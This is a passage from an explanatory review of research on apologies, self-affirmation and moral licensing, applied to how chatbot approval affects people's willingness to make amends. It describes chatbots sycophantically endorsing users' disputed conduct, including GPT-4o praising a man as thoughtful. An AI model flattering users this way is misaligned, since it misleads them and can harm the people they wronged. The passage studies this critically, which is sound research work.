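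Schumann and Dweck's experiments on this idea are less convincing than the diaries. In one, 45 people read an article claiming either that personality can change or that it can't, and wrote what they would say after imagined offenses such as letting a neighbor's plants wilt. Those who read that it can change admitted fault in 64% of their answers, compared with 46% in the other group (p = 0.03). In another, 100 people imagined arriving half an hour late to meet a friend, who was soaked by rain, and telling the friend that it was or wasn't their fault. They then completed word fragments such as "THREA_", which can become "threat" or "thread". After imagining an admission, people who had read that personality can change produced fewer anxious words, but the key result was right at the usual cutoff for significance (p = 0.05). A survey of 78 people linked believing that personality can change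 to accepting responsibility, also at p = 0.05. Marginal results from small samples often fail to replicate, and Schumann and Dweck call the two experiments slightly underpowered.

If the idea is right, a chatbot could do harm by telling a user that her conduct is part of her nature. "You're an introvert, and big parties aren't you" sounds kind, but it gives the sister little reason to behave differently next year. It might also make her less likely to agree, in Cheng and colleagues' survey, that she should change.

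*Refusing to apologize can have psychological benefits* (Okimoto, Wenzel and Hedrick, 2013) reports two studies. In the first, which had 228 participants according to the news site IOL, people recalled an offense for which they had apologized, refused to apologize or done neither. In the second, everyone recalled an offense, then some wrote an email apologizing, others wrote one refusing to, and the rest wrote nothing.

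Refusing to apologize had advantages over doing nothing in both studies, but so did apologizing. According to Scientific American's *The Advantages of Not Saying You Are Sorry*, people who wrote an email either refusing to apologize or apologizing felt more powerful and truer to their values than people who wrote nothing. In the first study, the refusers reported feeling the most powerful. IOL reported that they also had higher self-esteem than people who had apologized, which Scientific American does not mention.

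The second study, which used emails, is better evidence than the one based on memories because the researchers decided who would refuse to apologize. People tend to refuse when they think they were right, so in the memory study, the incident could explain why refusers felt true to themselves. But participants in the second study rated their feelings straight after the exercise, before any victim could have replied.

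If these results carry over to real quarrels, they suggest a particular risk for someone who has been avoiding the subject. A chatbot that endorses the sister's conduct gives her reasons to firmly refuse to apologize and can draft the message too. She might well feel better after sending it than she did while ignoring her brother, and take this as confirmation that she was right, although an apology might also have made her feel better. Cheng and colleagues' repair score would not show her change from avoidance to defiant refusal, since people doing either can score low.

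### Whether an apology will work

The sister may also keep quiet because she expects the conversation to be humiliating, or her brother to hang up. In *Forecasting Errors in the Averseness of Apologizing*, Leunissen, De Cremer and colleagues (2014) argue that people expect apologizing to be worse than it is. In their first experiment, business students decided how to split 60 chips between themselves and another player, who did not exist. The chips could earn them tickets in a prize draw. A rigged quiz then ensured that each student's split took effect, and most learned that they had been unfair. Some of these students typed an apology, while others only imagined apologizing. A third group imagined both the unfair split and the apology.

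The second experiment repeated the first with clearer instructions. In the third, people recruited online either remembered an apology they had made or imagined making one. The table gives average ratings, from 1 to 7, of how unpleasant apologizing was or would be.

| Experiment | Imagined offense and apology | Real offense, imagined apology | Real offense and apology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First (118 students) | 3.74 | 3.33 | 2.73 |
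| Second (89 students) | 3.21 | 3.27 | 2.45 |
| Third (164 people online) | 4.20 | not included | 3.49 (remembered) |

The last two columns are the fairest comparison, because everyone in them had been told that they had treated someone unfairly. The difference was not statistically significant in the first experiment (p = 0.08) but was in the second (p = 0.03).

The first experiment has other weaknesses. The researchers excluded seven of the 39 students told to apologize because an independent reader did not accept what they wrote as an apology. These may well have been the students who found apologizing hardest. If they had rated it 5 on average, the group's average would have been about 3.1 instead of 2.73, and most of the gap would have disappeared. More than a third of the participants had also split the chips evenly or generously, so any of them who were told they had been unfair had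 little to apologize for.

Only the third experiment had people rate the effects of an apology. People who remembered a real apology rated its good effects, such as forgiveness and a restored relationship, at 5.41, while people who imagined one rated the good effects they expected at only 3.82. The two groups differed much less on bad effects, such as the other person taking advantage of them. This fits Schumann's third barrier well, but part of the difference must come from which apologies people remember. Everyone in the first group had apologized, and people are more likely to apologize when they expect a good reception. The imagined offenses were also more deliberate than the remembered ones, although adjusting for this did not change the results.

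None of the three experiments tested whether these gloomy expectations stop people from apologizing. Leunissen and colleagues think they probably do, but leave the question to future research.

People on the receiving end seem to make the opposite mistake. In three experiments reported in *How important is an apology to you?* (2011), De Cremer and colleagues found that people who had been betrayed, or imagined they had been, valued an apology more when they imagined it than when they actually received it. So the sister may expect too little from apologizing, and her brother, who is still waiting to hear from her, may expect too much. The finding is also a reason to be cautious about Robbennolt's results, because the cyclist's apology was imaginary.

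A chatbot could strengthen this barrier by predicting that the brother won't listen, or weaken it by pointing out that people are often glad to get an apology. Telling the sister that she did nothing wrong does neither. Because the chatbots in Study 3 were instructed not to suggest an apology unless asked, many conversations may not have covered how an apology would go. In their survey, Cheng and colleagues did not ask participants whether they expected an apology to work or how unpleasant they thought it would be.

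### Imagined offenses and missing replications

In much of this research, people say what they would do after an imagined offense, and they probably overestimate their willingness to apologize. In the study of self-protection, participants rated their own willingness at 5.72 out of 7 and Joan's or John's at 5.00. The couples who kept diaries apologized for fewer than half of their real offenses. Those offenses were mostly milder, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that imagined scenarios make the barriers to apologizing look weaker than they are in ordinary life.

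A search in December 2026 found no preregistered replication by another team of the experiments on refusing to apologize, on expecting apologies to be unpleasant or on believing that people can change. Leunissen and colleagues did repeat their own chip experiment, with a smaller sample. Newer research mostly addresses other questions, and not all of it is more rigorous. Szanton and colleagues, for example, did not preregister their studies either.

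A much larger recent preregistered project included 5,471 people from 14 Mediterranean, East Asian and Anglo-Western societies. People from groups that put more emphasis on honor worried more about how apologizing would affect their image, relative to how not apologizing would. Honor in this sense includes a reputation for strength and toughness. Someone with that worry may already accept that she was wrong but fear looking weak if she says so. Hearing from a chatbot that her conduct was fine might then make little difference, because she was already holding back for a different reason.

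## Affirming other values can improve apologies

People may apologize better when they feel better about themselves, although the chatbot experiments might suggest the opposite. In the best-known experiments on this question, reported in *An affirmed self and a better apology* (Schumann, 2014), some participants wrote about a value that was important to them before they said how they would respond to someone they had hurt. Their apologies were more complete than other participants' and contained fewer defensive responses, such as excuses.

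This is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' results, because Schumann's participants felt better about something other than the offense, and nobody told them they had behaved well. It is less clear how far to trust Schumann's finding, since later studies of offenders have had mixed results and some early successes of similar exercises in schools have been hard to repeat.

### Steele's theory

The psychologist Claude Steele proposed self-affirmation theory in 1988. It assumes that people want to see themselves as good and capable overall, a self-image psychologists call self-integrity. They can tolerate particular failings as long as they keep that self-image.

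An offense threatens the offender's self-image, and Schumann points out that a full apology can add to the threat. Making excuses or blaming the victim protects the offender for a while but may make the victim angrier.

Steele's theory implies that people can also protect themselves by thinking about something else that gives them a sense of worth. Suppose the sister who left her brother off the party list is a nurse, and she spends ten minutes writing about why caring for her patients matters to her. Although none of this relates to the party, she can now see the missing invitation as one unkind act by someone with plenty to be proud of, which makes it easier to admit. She has less need to excuse it by telling herself that her brother would have started an argument with their father.

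If defensiveness was stopping her from seeing how hurt her brother was, she may decide after the exercise that she behaved worse than she had thought. The theory does not predict that she will think she did less wrong. The exercise should do little for someone who doesn't feel threatened, since that person has no defensiveness to reduce.

Psychologists have tested these ideas extensively in health research. According to *The impact of self-affirmation on health-behavior change* (2014), people who have affirmed themselves appear less defensive about information about health risks and more willing to change their behavior. For instance, a smoker might take a warning about cancer more seriously after writing about her friendships.

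### Schumann's experiments

In both of her experiments, Schumann randomly assigned participants to a values affirmation or a control exercise. In a typical values affirmation, people rank a list of values and then write about why their top choice matters, while the control group writes about a value they care little about. In *Helping the self help others* (Lindsay and Creswell, 2014), people wrote for only three minutes.

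Schumann's participants also recalled an unresolved conflict in which they had wronged the other person. They reported what they would say to that person, and independent observers checked each answer for the eight elements of an apology and the four defensive responses. In both experiments, people who had affirmed a value included more of the elements and fewer of the defensive responses.

In the second experiment, some participants did the writing exercise before they recalled the offense and others did it afterwards, and it helped in both cases. For those who recalled the offense first, the exercise could not have affected which offense they chose, whereas people who have just written about honesty might recall a different kind, perhaps one they already regret. Recalling the offense first is also closer to the situation of someone who turns to a chatbot after a quarrel. Schumann checked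 participants' mood as well and found that it did not explain the results.

Schumann's control group did a writing exercise that neither affirmed nor criticized them, so the difference between the groups shows the effect of affirmation alone. The chatbot experiments by Cheng and colleagues had no such group.

The two teams also measured different things. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they should apologize, while Schumann asked people what they would say and had observers judge how complete the apology was. The sister could write a much better apology after the exercise and be no more likely to send it. Because the completeness score counts elements, adding an offer of dinner could raise it even if she still does not admit she was wrong.

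The exercise may also work by making people care more about the person they hurt, and ruling out mood does not exclude this explanation. Lists of values usually include relationships with friends or family, and many people choose those. If the sister writes about how much her family means to her, she may feel warmer towards her brother. Her apology would then improve because she cared more about him, even if she felt no more secure about herself.

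Lindsay and Creswell addressed a similar question in their second experiment, testing whether affirmation increases compassion towards oneself or towards others. The results favored compassion towards oneself. In their first experiment, which had 58 participants, people who had affirmed a value did more to help when a shelf collapsed in the laboratory. Neither experiment was about people who had wronged someone, so the question remains open for apologies.

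### Later tests with offenders

A search in December 2026 found no direct replication of Schumann's experiments. The closest test is a University of Twente master's thesis, *VR-aided Victim-Offender Mediation* (Schmidt, 2023). Schmidt asked 119 students to think of an unresolved conflict in which they had harmed someone, almost the same request Schumann made. Some students then did a self-affirmation task. Separately, some apologized to a virtual-reality avatar that stood in for the victim. Schmidt expected affirmation to make the students less defensive and more willing to apologize, but it had no effect.

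Another Twente master's thesis, Smeenk's *Affirming Yourself as Imagined Offender* (2022), also found no effect. Smeenk had 105 people imagine that they were offenders. They wrote about either their most important value or their favorite landscape picture, then watched a 360-degree video that put them in the victim's position. The two groups did not differ in empathy for the victim, in taking responsibility, or in willingness to apologize and repair the harm.

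Smeenk's study is a weaker test of the theory than Schmidt's because its participants had not done anything wrong. Imagining an offense probably does little to threaten people's view of themselves as good, and Steele's theory predicts little or no effect without such a threat. Schmidt's result cannot be explained this way, because those students were thinking about people they had really harmed.

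In an exploratory analysis, Smeenk found that the choice of value seemed to matter, and suggested that offenders reflect on a moral value such as respect or trust. But participants chose their own values, and people who rank respect highest may be more ready to apologize whether or not they write about it. To tell whether the writing or people's existing values made the difference, a researcher would have to assign the values at random, but then some people would have to write about a value that means little to them.

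Both theses were also too small to reliably detect a modest effect. With 50 to 60 people in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.5 standard deviations, but it would miss an effect of 0.3 almost two times in three. Two null results are therefore quite likely even if affirmation helps a little. They are stronger evidence against a large effect.

In the most realistic test, *A Self-Affirmation Intervention For Responsible Parties in Restorative Justice*, Gehman (2025) recruited 116 offenders from nine restorative justice centers. In restorative justice, offenders learn about the harm they caused and agree to a "contract", a set of steps to make amends and take part in the community. The participants wrote for ten minutes about either their values or a neutral topic, then answered questions. Four months later, Gehman recorded who had completed their contract.

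Offenders who had written about their values reported feeling readier to carry out the contract and understanding other people's perspectives better. But they did not take more responsibility, and they were no more likely to complete the contract. The responsibility result weakens the case for using the exercise to improve apologies, because taking responsibility is the part of an apology that defensiveness obstructs, according to Steele's theory. Responsibility may not have increased because people who agree to restorative justice have often accepted some already, which leaves less room for improvement.

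Gehman's results give some support to both explanations of how the exercise works. Self-integrity accounted statistically for the increase in readiness, as Steele's theory predicts. The improvement in understanding other people was instead associated with feeling connected to others. This analysis can't establish what caused what, because participants answered the questions about feelings and outcomes in the same sitting. It does suggest that a values exercise may do more than make people less defensive.

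Evidence from bystanders is more encouraging. In *Self-affirmation and False Allegations*, about 250 people read about a fictional girl, Zoe, who said her mother's boyfriend had sexually abused her. Readers who had affirmed themselves blamed Zoe about a third less than the others did, blamed the boyfriend more, and saw what had happened as more harmful. Blaming the victim and minimizing harm are two defenses offenders use, so one would hope to see these changes in someone who owes an apology. But the readers hadn't hurt anyone, and the evidence that they blamed Zoe less was not especially strong (p = 0.03).

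### How well values exercises replicate

Few studies have tested how affirmation affects apologies, so its results in other settings are a useful guide. Most of the large trials have been in schools. The theory behind them is that pupils from groups stereotyped as poor students worry about confirming the stereotype, and that writing about their values makes this worry less damaging.

The early results were impressive for such a simple exercise. In a 2006 study by Geoffrey Cohen and colleagues, Black American students who did it raised their grade point average by 0.24 points, and those with low grades raised it by 0.41. *A conceptual replication study of a self-affirmation intervention* (2022), by See, Morris and colleagues, describes several later successes but also lists four studies that found no effect, including a large-scale replication that Hanselman and colleagues published in 2017.

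See and colleagues offer reasons for some of these failures. In one study, researchers rather than teachers handed out the instructions, so students may have realized they were taking part in research. In another, the exercise came after the start of term, when students may already have begun to struggle. These explanations are plausible, but they came after the results were known. If the exercise works only with the right timing and setting, and with participants who don't know its purpose, it will be hard to tell whether a test failed because it was badly run or because the exercise doesn't work.

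Affirming a value may remind people of a related threat, a risk that is especially relevant to apologies. In a Dutch study of pupils from mostly Moroccan and Turkish families, many wrote about religion, which may have reminded them of the prejudice they faced because Islam had attracted hostile media coverage. *Sustaining the integrity of the threatened self*, a trial with people applying for welfare benefits in the Netherlands, found that affirmation increased negative feelings of self-worth among applicants who had recently had a job, possibly by reminding them that they had lost it. Similarly, writing about family loyalty might make the sister feel worse about the party, so writing about her patients might be safer.

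Reports on a large English trial describe its small effect differently. In the Education Endowment Foundation's *Writing about Values*, pupils wrote short essays during English lessons, and neither they nor their teachers knew why. The foundation's summary covers 5,619 pupils in 29 schools. Disadvantaged pupils who wrote about their own values made slightly more progress than those who did not, but further analysis put the effect close to zero. A later analysis of a younger year group found much the same. See and colleagues, writing about the same program with 10,807 pupils, concluded that the intervention "can be successfully replicated". Both descriptions are compatible with a slight benefit, but the foundation's is more useful for deciding how much to expect from the exercise.

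Averages across many studies vary a good deal:

| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Average effect, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and colleagues | 58 classroom studies of grades | 0.15 for students facing a threat to their identity, 0.01 for others |
| *Effectiveness of Self-Affirmation Interventions in Educational Settings* | 144 studies in education | 0.41 |
| *The impact of self-affirmation interventions on well-being* | 129 tests in the general population | 0.22 to 0.32, depending on the outcome |

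*A meta-analysis of the effect of values affirmation on academic achievement* (Wu, Spreckelsen and Cohen, 2021) provides the best support for Steele's theory. Only students who faced a threat benefited, as the theory predicts. But the effect was small and varied considerably between studies.

The average in *Effectiveness of Self-Affirmation Interventions in Educational Settings* is nearly three times as large. It covers changes in attitudes as well as behavior, and it may be easier to change what students say about themselves than to change their grades. Publication bias could also explain some of the gap. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so an average of published studies tends to be too high, especially when many of them are small.

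The most recent of the three, *The impact of self-affirmation interventions on well-being* (2025), is open to the same concern because all 129 tests came from published articles. The largest average effect, 0.32, was on how people saw themselves. In Steele's theory this change comes first, so the result suggests that values exercises modestly improve people's self-image. The benefits also lasted, and the reduction in psychological barriers was larger in later measurements than straight after the exercise. These results don't show whether the same people became better at admitting fault.

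The research on offenders is a small example of how publication bias can arise. Schumann's two positive results appeared in a journal, as did Gehman's mixed results, in *A Self-Affirmation Intervention for Responsible Parties in Restorative Justice* (2025). The two studies that found no effect are in a university's collection of student theses. Master's theses seldom reach journals whatever they find, so these results could be missing from journals without anyone having suppressed them. But a reviewer who searched only journals would think much better of affirmation than one who read all the studies.

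If affirmation affects apologies about as much as it affects grades or well-being, the true effect is probably between 0.15 and 0.3. An experiment would need roughly 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3, and about 700 in each to detect 0.15. None of the later studies with offenders had groups close to these sizes.

Schumann's finding is therefore a reasonable basis for a larger experiment, but it is too weak to support advising people to write about their values before they apologize. It is still some evidence against the idea that any boost to self-image makes people less willing to admit fault. Schumann found the opposite, and neither the two theses nor Gehman's study found that affirmation made offenders less willing to make amends.

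### How approval differs from a values exercise

A values exercise and a chatbot's endorsement can both leave the sister feeling better, but they do it in different ways.

| | Values exercise | Action endorsement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who speaks | The sister, in her own words | The chatbot |
| About what | Something she values, usually unrelated to the party | Her decision not to invite her brother |
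| What happens to fault | Nobody comments on it | The chatbot tells her that she did nothing wrong |

The last row matters most for an apology. If the sister half knows that she was unkind, she will still half know it after writing about her patients, and may feel secure enough to admit it. Reading instead that she did nothing wrong may make her stop believing that she was unkind, and feeling secure would then do little to help her apologize.

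This also limits what a values exercise can do. If the sister sincerely believes that adults may invite whomever they like, and isn't using the principle to avoid feeling guilty, writing about nursing gives her no reason to change her mind. Someone would have to tell her how her brother saw the party. The exercise might help her listen, as it seems to help people accept unwelcome information about their health.

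The source of the affirmation also matters. When the sister writes about her own values, she draws on what she already believes about herself and gets no new opinion about the quarrel. A chatbot that tells her she was right gives her what seems like a second opinion, which she can quote to her brother.

A chatbot could ask her to write about something she values before they discuss the party, but Cheng and colleagues did not test this. See and colleagues cite evidence that people benefit less from a values exercise when they know its purpose, so introducing it with "write about your work so that you'll feel able to apologize" could make it less effective.

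Telling her "you're a caring person" falls between the two. The praise comes from the chatbot, as an endorsement of her conduct would, but the chatbot does not judge what she did about the party, so she can still conclude that she was wrong. Schumann's results do not show that this would help, because her participants affirmed themselves in writing and received no praise. The compliment is also about kindness, which leaving her brother out calls into question. If the sister takes it as evidence that she can't have been unkind to him, it will have much the same effect as telling her that she did nothing wrong.

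## Approving the disputed act

Older research suggests two ways that approving of the disputed act, such as telling a woman she was right not to invite her brother, could make people less willing to make amends. A few small experiments on self-justification suggest that some praise pushes people to defend what they did. A far larger literature on moral licensing suggests that people who feel sure of their own goodness allow themselves to behave worse, but many attempts to repeat its findings have failed.

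### Praise for the quality in question

People tend to feel uncomfortable when they have acted against their own beliefs or standards. Psychologists call this cognitive dissonance, and people can relieve it by changing the belief to fit the act. Researchers often produce dissonance by getting people to argue for something they disagree with, while letting them feel that they chose to.

*When bad things happen to good feedback* (Blanton, Cooper and colleagues, 1997) used this method to study praise. *The promise and peril of self-affirmation in de-escalation of commitment* (Sivanathan, Molden and colleagues, 2008), which built on that study, reports that the participants made statements against funding for disabled students, which called their compassion into question. They were all then praised for either their creativity or their compassion. Praise for creativity reduced their later attempts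 to justify themselves, but praise for compassion increased them.

Blanton and colleagues argue that praise of this sort reminds people of the standard they have just broken. People who have just argued that disabled students should get less money find it hard to enjoy being called compassionate. They can resolve the conflict by deciding that their argument was reasonable.

A later test casts some doubt on the method. If dissonance is what changes people's opinions, those who felt free to refuse should change theirs more than those who had little choice, because they can't tell themselves that someone made them do it. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) found no significant difference between the two groups. Participants who had argued against their own opinions did end up with different opinions from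 those who had written about something neutral, but they may have been persuaded by their own arguments. This doesn't contradict Blanton and colleagues' result, which concerned kinds of praise, but it makes their explanation less certain.

Sivanathan and colleagues studied business decisions that had gone wrong. In one experiment, 56 students learned about a company with two divisions. Most of them played its finance chief and chose which division should get $10 million for research. Whichever division they chose did badly over the next five simulated years, and they then had another $20 million to divide between the two. Before dividing it, some filled in a questionnaire about the value that mattered most to them, and others about the value that mattered least.

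Students who had considered their most important value gave the failing division $8.6 million on average, while those who had considered an unimportant one gave $12.6 million (d = 0.94). Another group, who learned that somebody else had made the first decision, gave $10.2 million. Thinking about an important value seems to have freed people from the need to prove that their first choice was sound, much as Schumann's writing exercise seemed to free people from making excuses.

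The next experiment varied the target of the praise. Its 84 students hired a trader for an investment bank and then saw five years of poor results. Two of the three groups had earlier guessed the number of dots on a screen and answered a questionnaire. They now heard that they had scored in the top 10% of their university, either for creative thinking or for decision-making. The third group had done neither task and received no praise. Everyone then rated how promotable the trader was, how much time they would spend training the trader and how closely they would work with the trader.

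Students praised for decision-making were more committed to the trader than students who received no praise (d = 0.65), while those praised for creativity were less committed (d = 0.56). Unlike the chatbot experiments, this one included a group without praise, so it shows that praise for the relevant skill made people stick to their decision more than no praise did.

These effects are large, but each group in the trader experiment had only 27 to 29 students, enough to reliably detect only differences of about three quarters of a standard deviation or more. The results are also close to the usual cutoff for significance (p = 0.05 for creativity and 0.02 for decision-making). Creativity was also somewhat related to the hiring task. When 23 other students rated how relevant various traits were to the task, decision-making averaged 6.3 and creativity 5.5.

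The result also has a simpler explanation. A student who has just been told she is among the best decision-makers at her university has reason to think she chose a good trader who had some bad years. She might stay committed to the trader without feeling threatened. Sivanathan and colleagues did not measure how threatened the students felt, so their results don't show whether students were being defensive or taking the feedback seriously.

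### From bad investments to quarrels

These experiments could reconcile Schumann's findings with those of Cheng and colleagues. Praise or reflection about something unrelated to a mistake makes people secure enough to admit it, while praise closely related to the mistake makes them defend it. Feeling good about oneself could therefore help or hinder an apology.

Leaving the brother out again might be the quarrel's equivalent of putting more money into the failing division. If the sister doesn't invite him at Christmas either, not inviting him to the birthday party looks less like a lapse and more like a reasonable policy. Of the items in Cheng and colleagues' survey, the one about changing oneself comes closest to measuring this, because it is about whether the person should prevent a repeat.

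Chatbots sometimes praise the quality that the user's conduct calls into question. GPT-4o praised the man who had announced his wife's pregnancy in front of his grieving sister-in-law for being thoughtful about it. If Blanton and colleagues are right, that compliment could have made him more defensive even without the accompanying verdict that he was not in the wrong.

Approving a disputed act is different from praising the person who did it. Blanton and colleagues praised people for compassion but did not tell them that opposing the funding was right, and Sivanathan and colleagues did not tell anyone that the trader was a good hire. In both cases, the participants had to come up with their own justification, whereas a chatbot that says "you did nothing wrong" supplies one.

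Both kinds of reply could leave the sister less willing to apologize, but she should feel different after each. If the chatbot tells her she is caring, she may feel slightly uneasy and start listing reasons why the small party was necessary. If it tells her she did nothing wrong, she may just feel relieved. Cheng and colleagues did not measure unease, so their results can't show which reaction people had. The simplest explanation for the study's rightness ratings, and one that needs no theory of self-justification, is that many people believed what the chatbot told them.

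The business experiments also had no victim, so students who gave a failing division less money did not hear from a hurt person or have to face one afterwards. The same praise might have weaker effects in a quarrel, where concern for the other person also affects what people do.

### Moral credits and moral credentials

Moral licensing is a proposed effect in which evidence of one's own goodness makes it easier to behave badly later. Psychologists have two accounts of how it might work. In one, good deeds earn people moral credits that offset bad ones. The sister might reason that she drove her brother to hospital appointments all spring and is entitled to one selfish evening. She would still think that leaving him out was unkind, but believe that her earlier help made up for it.

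In the other account, good deeds act as moral credentials, which change how a person sees a doubtful act. The sister might stop thinking she was unkind, reasoning that she has always included her brother and so must have left him out this time because of the size of the table.

The chatbot reply "You did what's right for you", an example from Cheng and colleagues, is closer to a credential than a credit because it makes the act look acceptable. It isn't a perfect fit, since the reply approves the act without mentioning any good deed that could serve as a credential. A reply based on credits would be something like "after all you've done for him, you deserve a night off".

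The two accounts predict different survey answers. If the sister thinks she has made up for her unkindness, she should become less willing to make amends while still rating herself as in the wrong. If the act no longer seems unkind to her, she should also rate her own conduct more favorably. In all three of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the groups differed more in how right they felt than in how much they intended to repair the relationship, a pattern that credits alone would not produce.

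Cheng and colleagues warn that unwarranted affirmation may let people act on a distorted view of their experiences, and they cite the classic study of credentials by Monin and Miller (2001). *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* reports three experiments with Princeton undergraduates. In the first, some students began by judging five sexist statements, such as the claim that most women are not really smart, while others judged milder versions about "some women". Those who saw the harsher wording rejected more of the statements, an average of 4.2 out of five compared with 2.5.

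The students then imagined running a cement company and said whether a job negotiating with builders suited a man or a woman better. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant no preference, those who had judged the harsher statements averaged 4.8, compared with 4.3 for those who had judged the milder ones and 4.5 for those who had seen none. Only men showed the effect. Monin and Miller suggest that the harsher statements may have insulted the women instead of making them feel good about themselves.

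In the second experiment, 132 students first chose one of five applicants for a consulting job. One applicant was clearly the best, and the researchers varied whether this was a white man, a white woman or a Black man. Students whose best applicant was the woman or the Black man were then slightly more willing to say that a different job suited a man or a white person better (4.8 compared with 4.4). Choosing the strongest candidate is very weak evidence that someone is unprejudiced, yet it seemed to be enough to produce this effect. If so, a compliment from a chatbot might have a similar effect.

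But Monin and Miller's work differs from the chatbot case in two important ways. They deliberately studied people who gave themselves the evidence by how they acted, and contrasted this with research in which somebody else supplied it. Chatbot users get their evidence from the chatbot. The credentials in the study also came before the doubtful choice, whereas the sister has already left her brother out when she asks for an opinion. Licensing could only affect what she does next, such as ignoring his message.

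Monin and Miller also argue that credentials make people more comfortable doing what they already wanted to do, without making them want it more. On this view, approval would matter most for someone who would rather not apologize but feels she ought to. If the sister misses her brother and wants to ring him, approval should make little difference.

### How well licensing replicates

In *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015), Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.31. The studies averaged about 81 people each, but a study would need roughly 330, in two equal groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. With 81 people, the chance is only a little more than a quarter. Published studies also tended to report larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that the average was too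 high.

In *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (2019), Kuper and Bott tried to correct for publication bias by applying two statistical methods to a dataset from earlier meta-analyses. The first uses the relationship between studies' precision and their results to estimate what a very precise study would find. It gave an effect of −0.05, which is essentially zero. The second estimates how much more likely significant results are to be published, and it gave an effect of 0.18. Kuper and Bott think the first figure may be too low and the second too high.

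An earlier failed replication is the most relevant to compliments. Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin found in 2009 that people who wrote about themselves using positive words gave less to charity and cooperated less. Writing about yourself this way is fairly close to being told that you are a good person. In *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (2014), Blanken and colleagues repeated the work with 105 students, then 150 students, then 940 people online. They chose the sample sizes to have a 95% chance of detecting the expected effect, but none of the three attempts confirmed it.

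In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) narrowed 224 articles down to about 110 experiments that could run online, then assigned a random selection to doctoral students to repeat. They chose at random because a single failed replication might reflect a badly chosen study. Each replication used two and a half times as many participants as the original. The team preregistered the methods and analyses, and a second student checked each one.

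The replications covered 25 findings. Of these, 73% had shown licensing in the original studies, but only 8% did in the replications, and one of those two results was only marginally significant. Another 20% showed moral consistency, where people who have done or thought about something good go on to behave better, and 72% showed no significant effect. The original studies typically had only an 11% chance of detecting effects as small as the ones in the replications.

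Moral consistency would have the opposite effect on the sister. If a chatbot tells her that she is a caring person, she might ring her brother because a caring person would. The audit supports consistency more than licensing, although the examples of consistency came from charitable giving and environmental behavior, not apologies.

Monin and Miller's credentials effect has replicated somewhat better. Donnelly and colleagues note that Many Labs 3, in which many laboratories repeated the same experiments, reproduced the effect at a smaller size. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated the study with added tests, after reviewers had approved their plan. They found no evidence that credentials from a different area of life license people less than those from the same area. If that holds for quarrels, praise for the sister's nursing might license her as much as praise for her kindness, the reverse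 of what self-affirmation theory predicts.

### Licensing in private

Moral licensing, or behaving worse after a good deed, might be stronger when other people are watching, because a person with a good reputation can get away with more. Rotella, Jung and colleagues tested this in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, which combined 115 experiments with a total of 21,770 participants. The effect size was 0.65 when someone observed the participants and 0.13 when nobody did. After correction for publication bias, the figures were 0.51 and −0.01.

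This may explain some of the failed replications, because online participants are usually alone. Donnelly and colleagues ran all of their replications online and list this as a limitation. But the experiments that Rotella and colleagues compared may have differed in more than whether anyone was watching, so their result is weaker evidence than an experiment that varied only observation would provide.

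Monin and Miller, however, concluded from their third experiment that credentials partly reassure people about themselves. Some students made the consulting choice and then answered a question about hiring a police officer for a second experimenter, who seemed to know nothing about that choice. They favored a white officer about as much (4.8) as students who answered both questions for the same experimenter (4.9), and more than students without credentials (4.2). But the evidence is thin, with only 30 students in three groups, and the students were still answering to someone.

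Most people consult a chatbot about a quarrel alone, and the person they have upset doesn't see the conversation. If licensing requires an audience, private approval from a chatbot should produce little of it, and Cheng and colleagues' online participants would have been among the people least likely to show it. If licensing is really as weak as it appears in online studies, it would also contribute little. In either case, it is unlikely to be the main explanation for the chatbot results.

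The reply might matter more once the sister shows it to others. She could send her mother a screenshot in which the chatbot calls her a generous sister who did nothing wrong, and then feel freer to tell the family she won't apologize. The screenshot would be a credential her audience can see. None of the experiments on chatbots and apologies described so far had participants share the reply with anyone they knew.

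### An experiment on the target of praise

Those chatbot experiments also don't compare praise for the disputed act with praise for an unrelated quality. A direct comparison would show whether the results for values, traders and prejudice hold in conversations about real quarrels.

Participants could describe a recent, unresolved conflict and rate how right they had been, how uneasy they felt and how willing they were to make amends. Four groups would then each talk to a different chatbot. The first chatbot would discuss the conflict without praise or a verdict, the second would praise something unrelated to the conflict, the third would praise the quality that the participant's conduct had called into question, and the fourth would say that the participant had done nothing wrong. Only the fourth would comment on who was at fault. A fifth group would write about the conflict without talking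 to a chatbot, in case people assume approval when a chatbot doesn't comment on fault.

The table shows what each explanation predicts for the sister, compared with talking to the chatbot that gives no praise or verdict.

| Explanation | "You're a devoted nurse" | "You're a caring sister" | "You did nothing wrong" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-affirmation and self-justification | More willing to make amends | Less willing, and more uneasy | Less willing, and less uneasy |
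| Moral credits | Less willing, but still admits fault | Less willing, but still admits fault | Little change, as no good deed is mentioned |
| Moral credentials | Possibly less willing | Less willing, and feels more in the right | Less willing, and feels more in the right |
| Moral consistency | Little change | More willing | No clear prediction |
| She takes the reply as information | No change | Slightly less willing | Much less willing |

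Approval of the act, in the last column, is the least useful for telling the explanations apart, because most of them predict that it will make people less willing to make amends. Praise for nursing is more informative, because if it makes people more willing, that supports self-affirmation and counts against moral credits. Praise for being a caring sister would help distinguish self-justification from consistency. Measuring unease would help show whether people who became less willing were defending themselves or had simply taken the compliment as evidence.

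Different conflicts call different qualities into question, so the praise would have to vary. Praise for kindness would suit someone who left a sibling out, but someone who revealed a friend's secret would need praise for loyalty. Independent readers could check that the praise fits the conflict and does not imply a verdict on the disputed act. The praise should also be true. Before the chat, participants could describe something they had done well at work and something kind they had done for the other person, so that the chatbot could praise real actions instead of using invented test scores, as Sivanathan and colleagues did.

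The researchers should report the three repair statements separately and ask participants to write the message they would send. Someone who feels she has earned a selfish evening might still write "I was wrong to leave you out" without offering dinner, while someone who thinks she did nothing wrong might offer dinner without admitting fault. The researchers could also follow up a week later to ask participants whether they had been in touch.

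The experiment would need about 400 people in each of its five groups, or about 2,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two groups. It would need more than twice as many people if approval accounts for only half of the gap in repair intention in Study 3.

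## Relief from guilt

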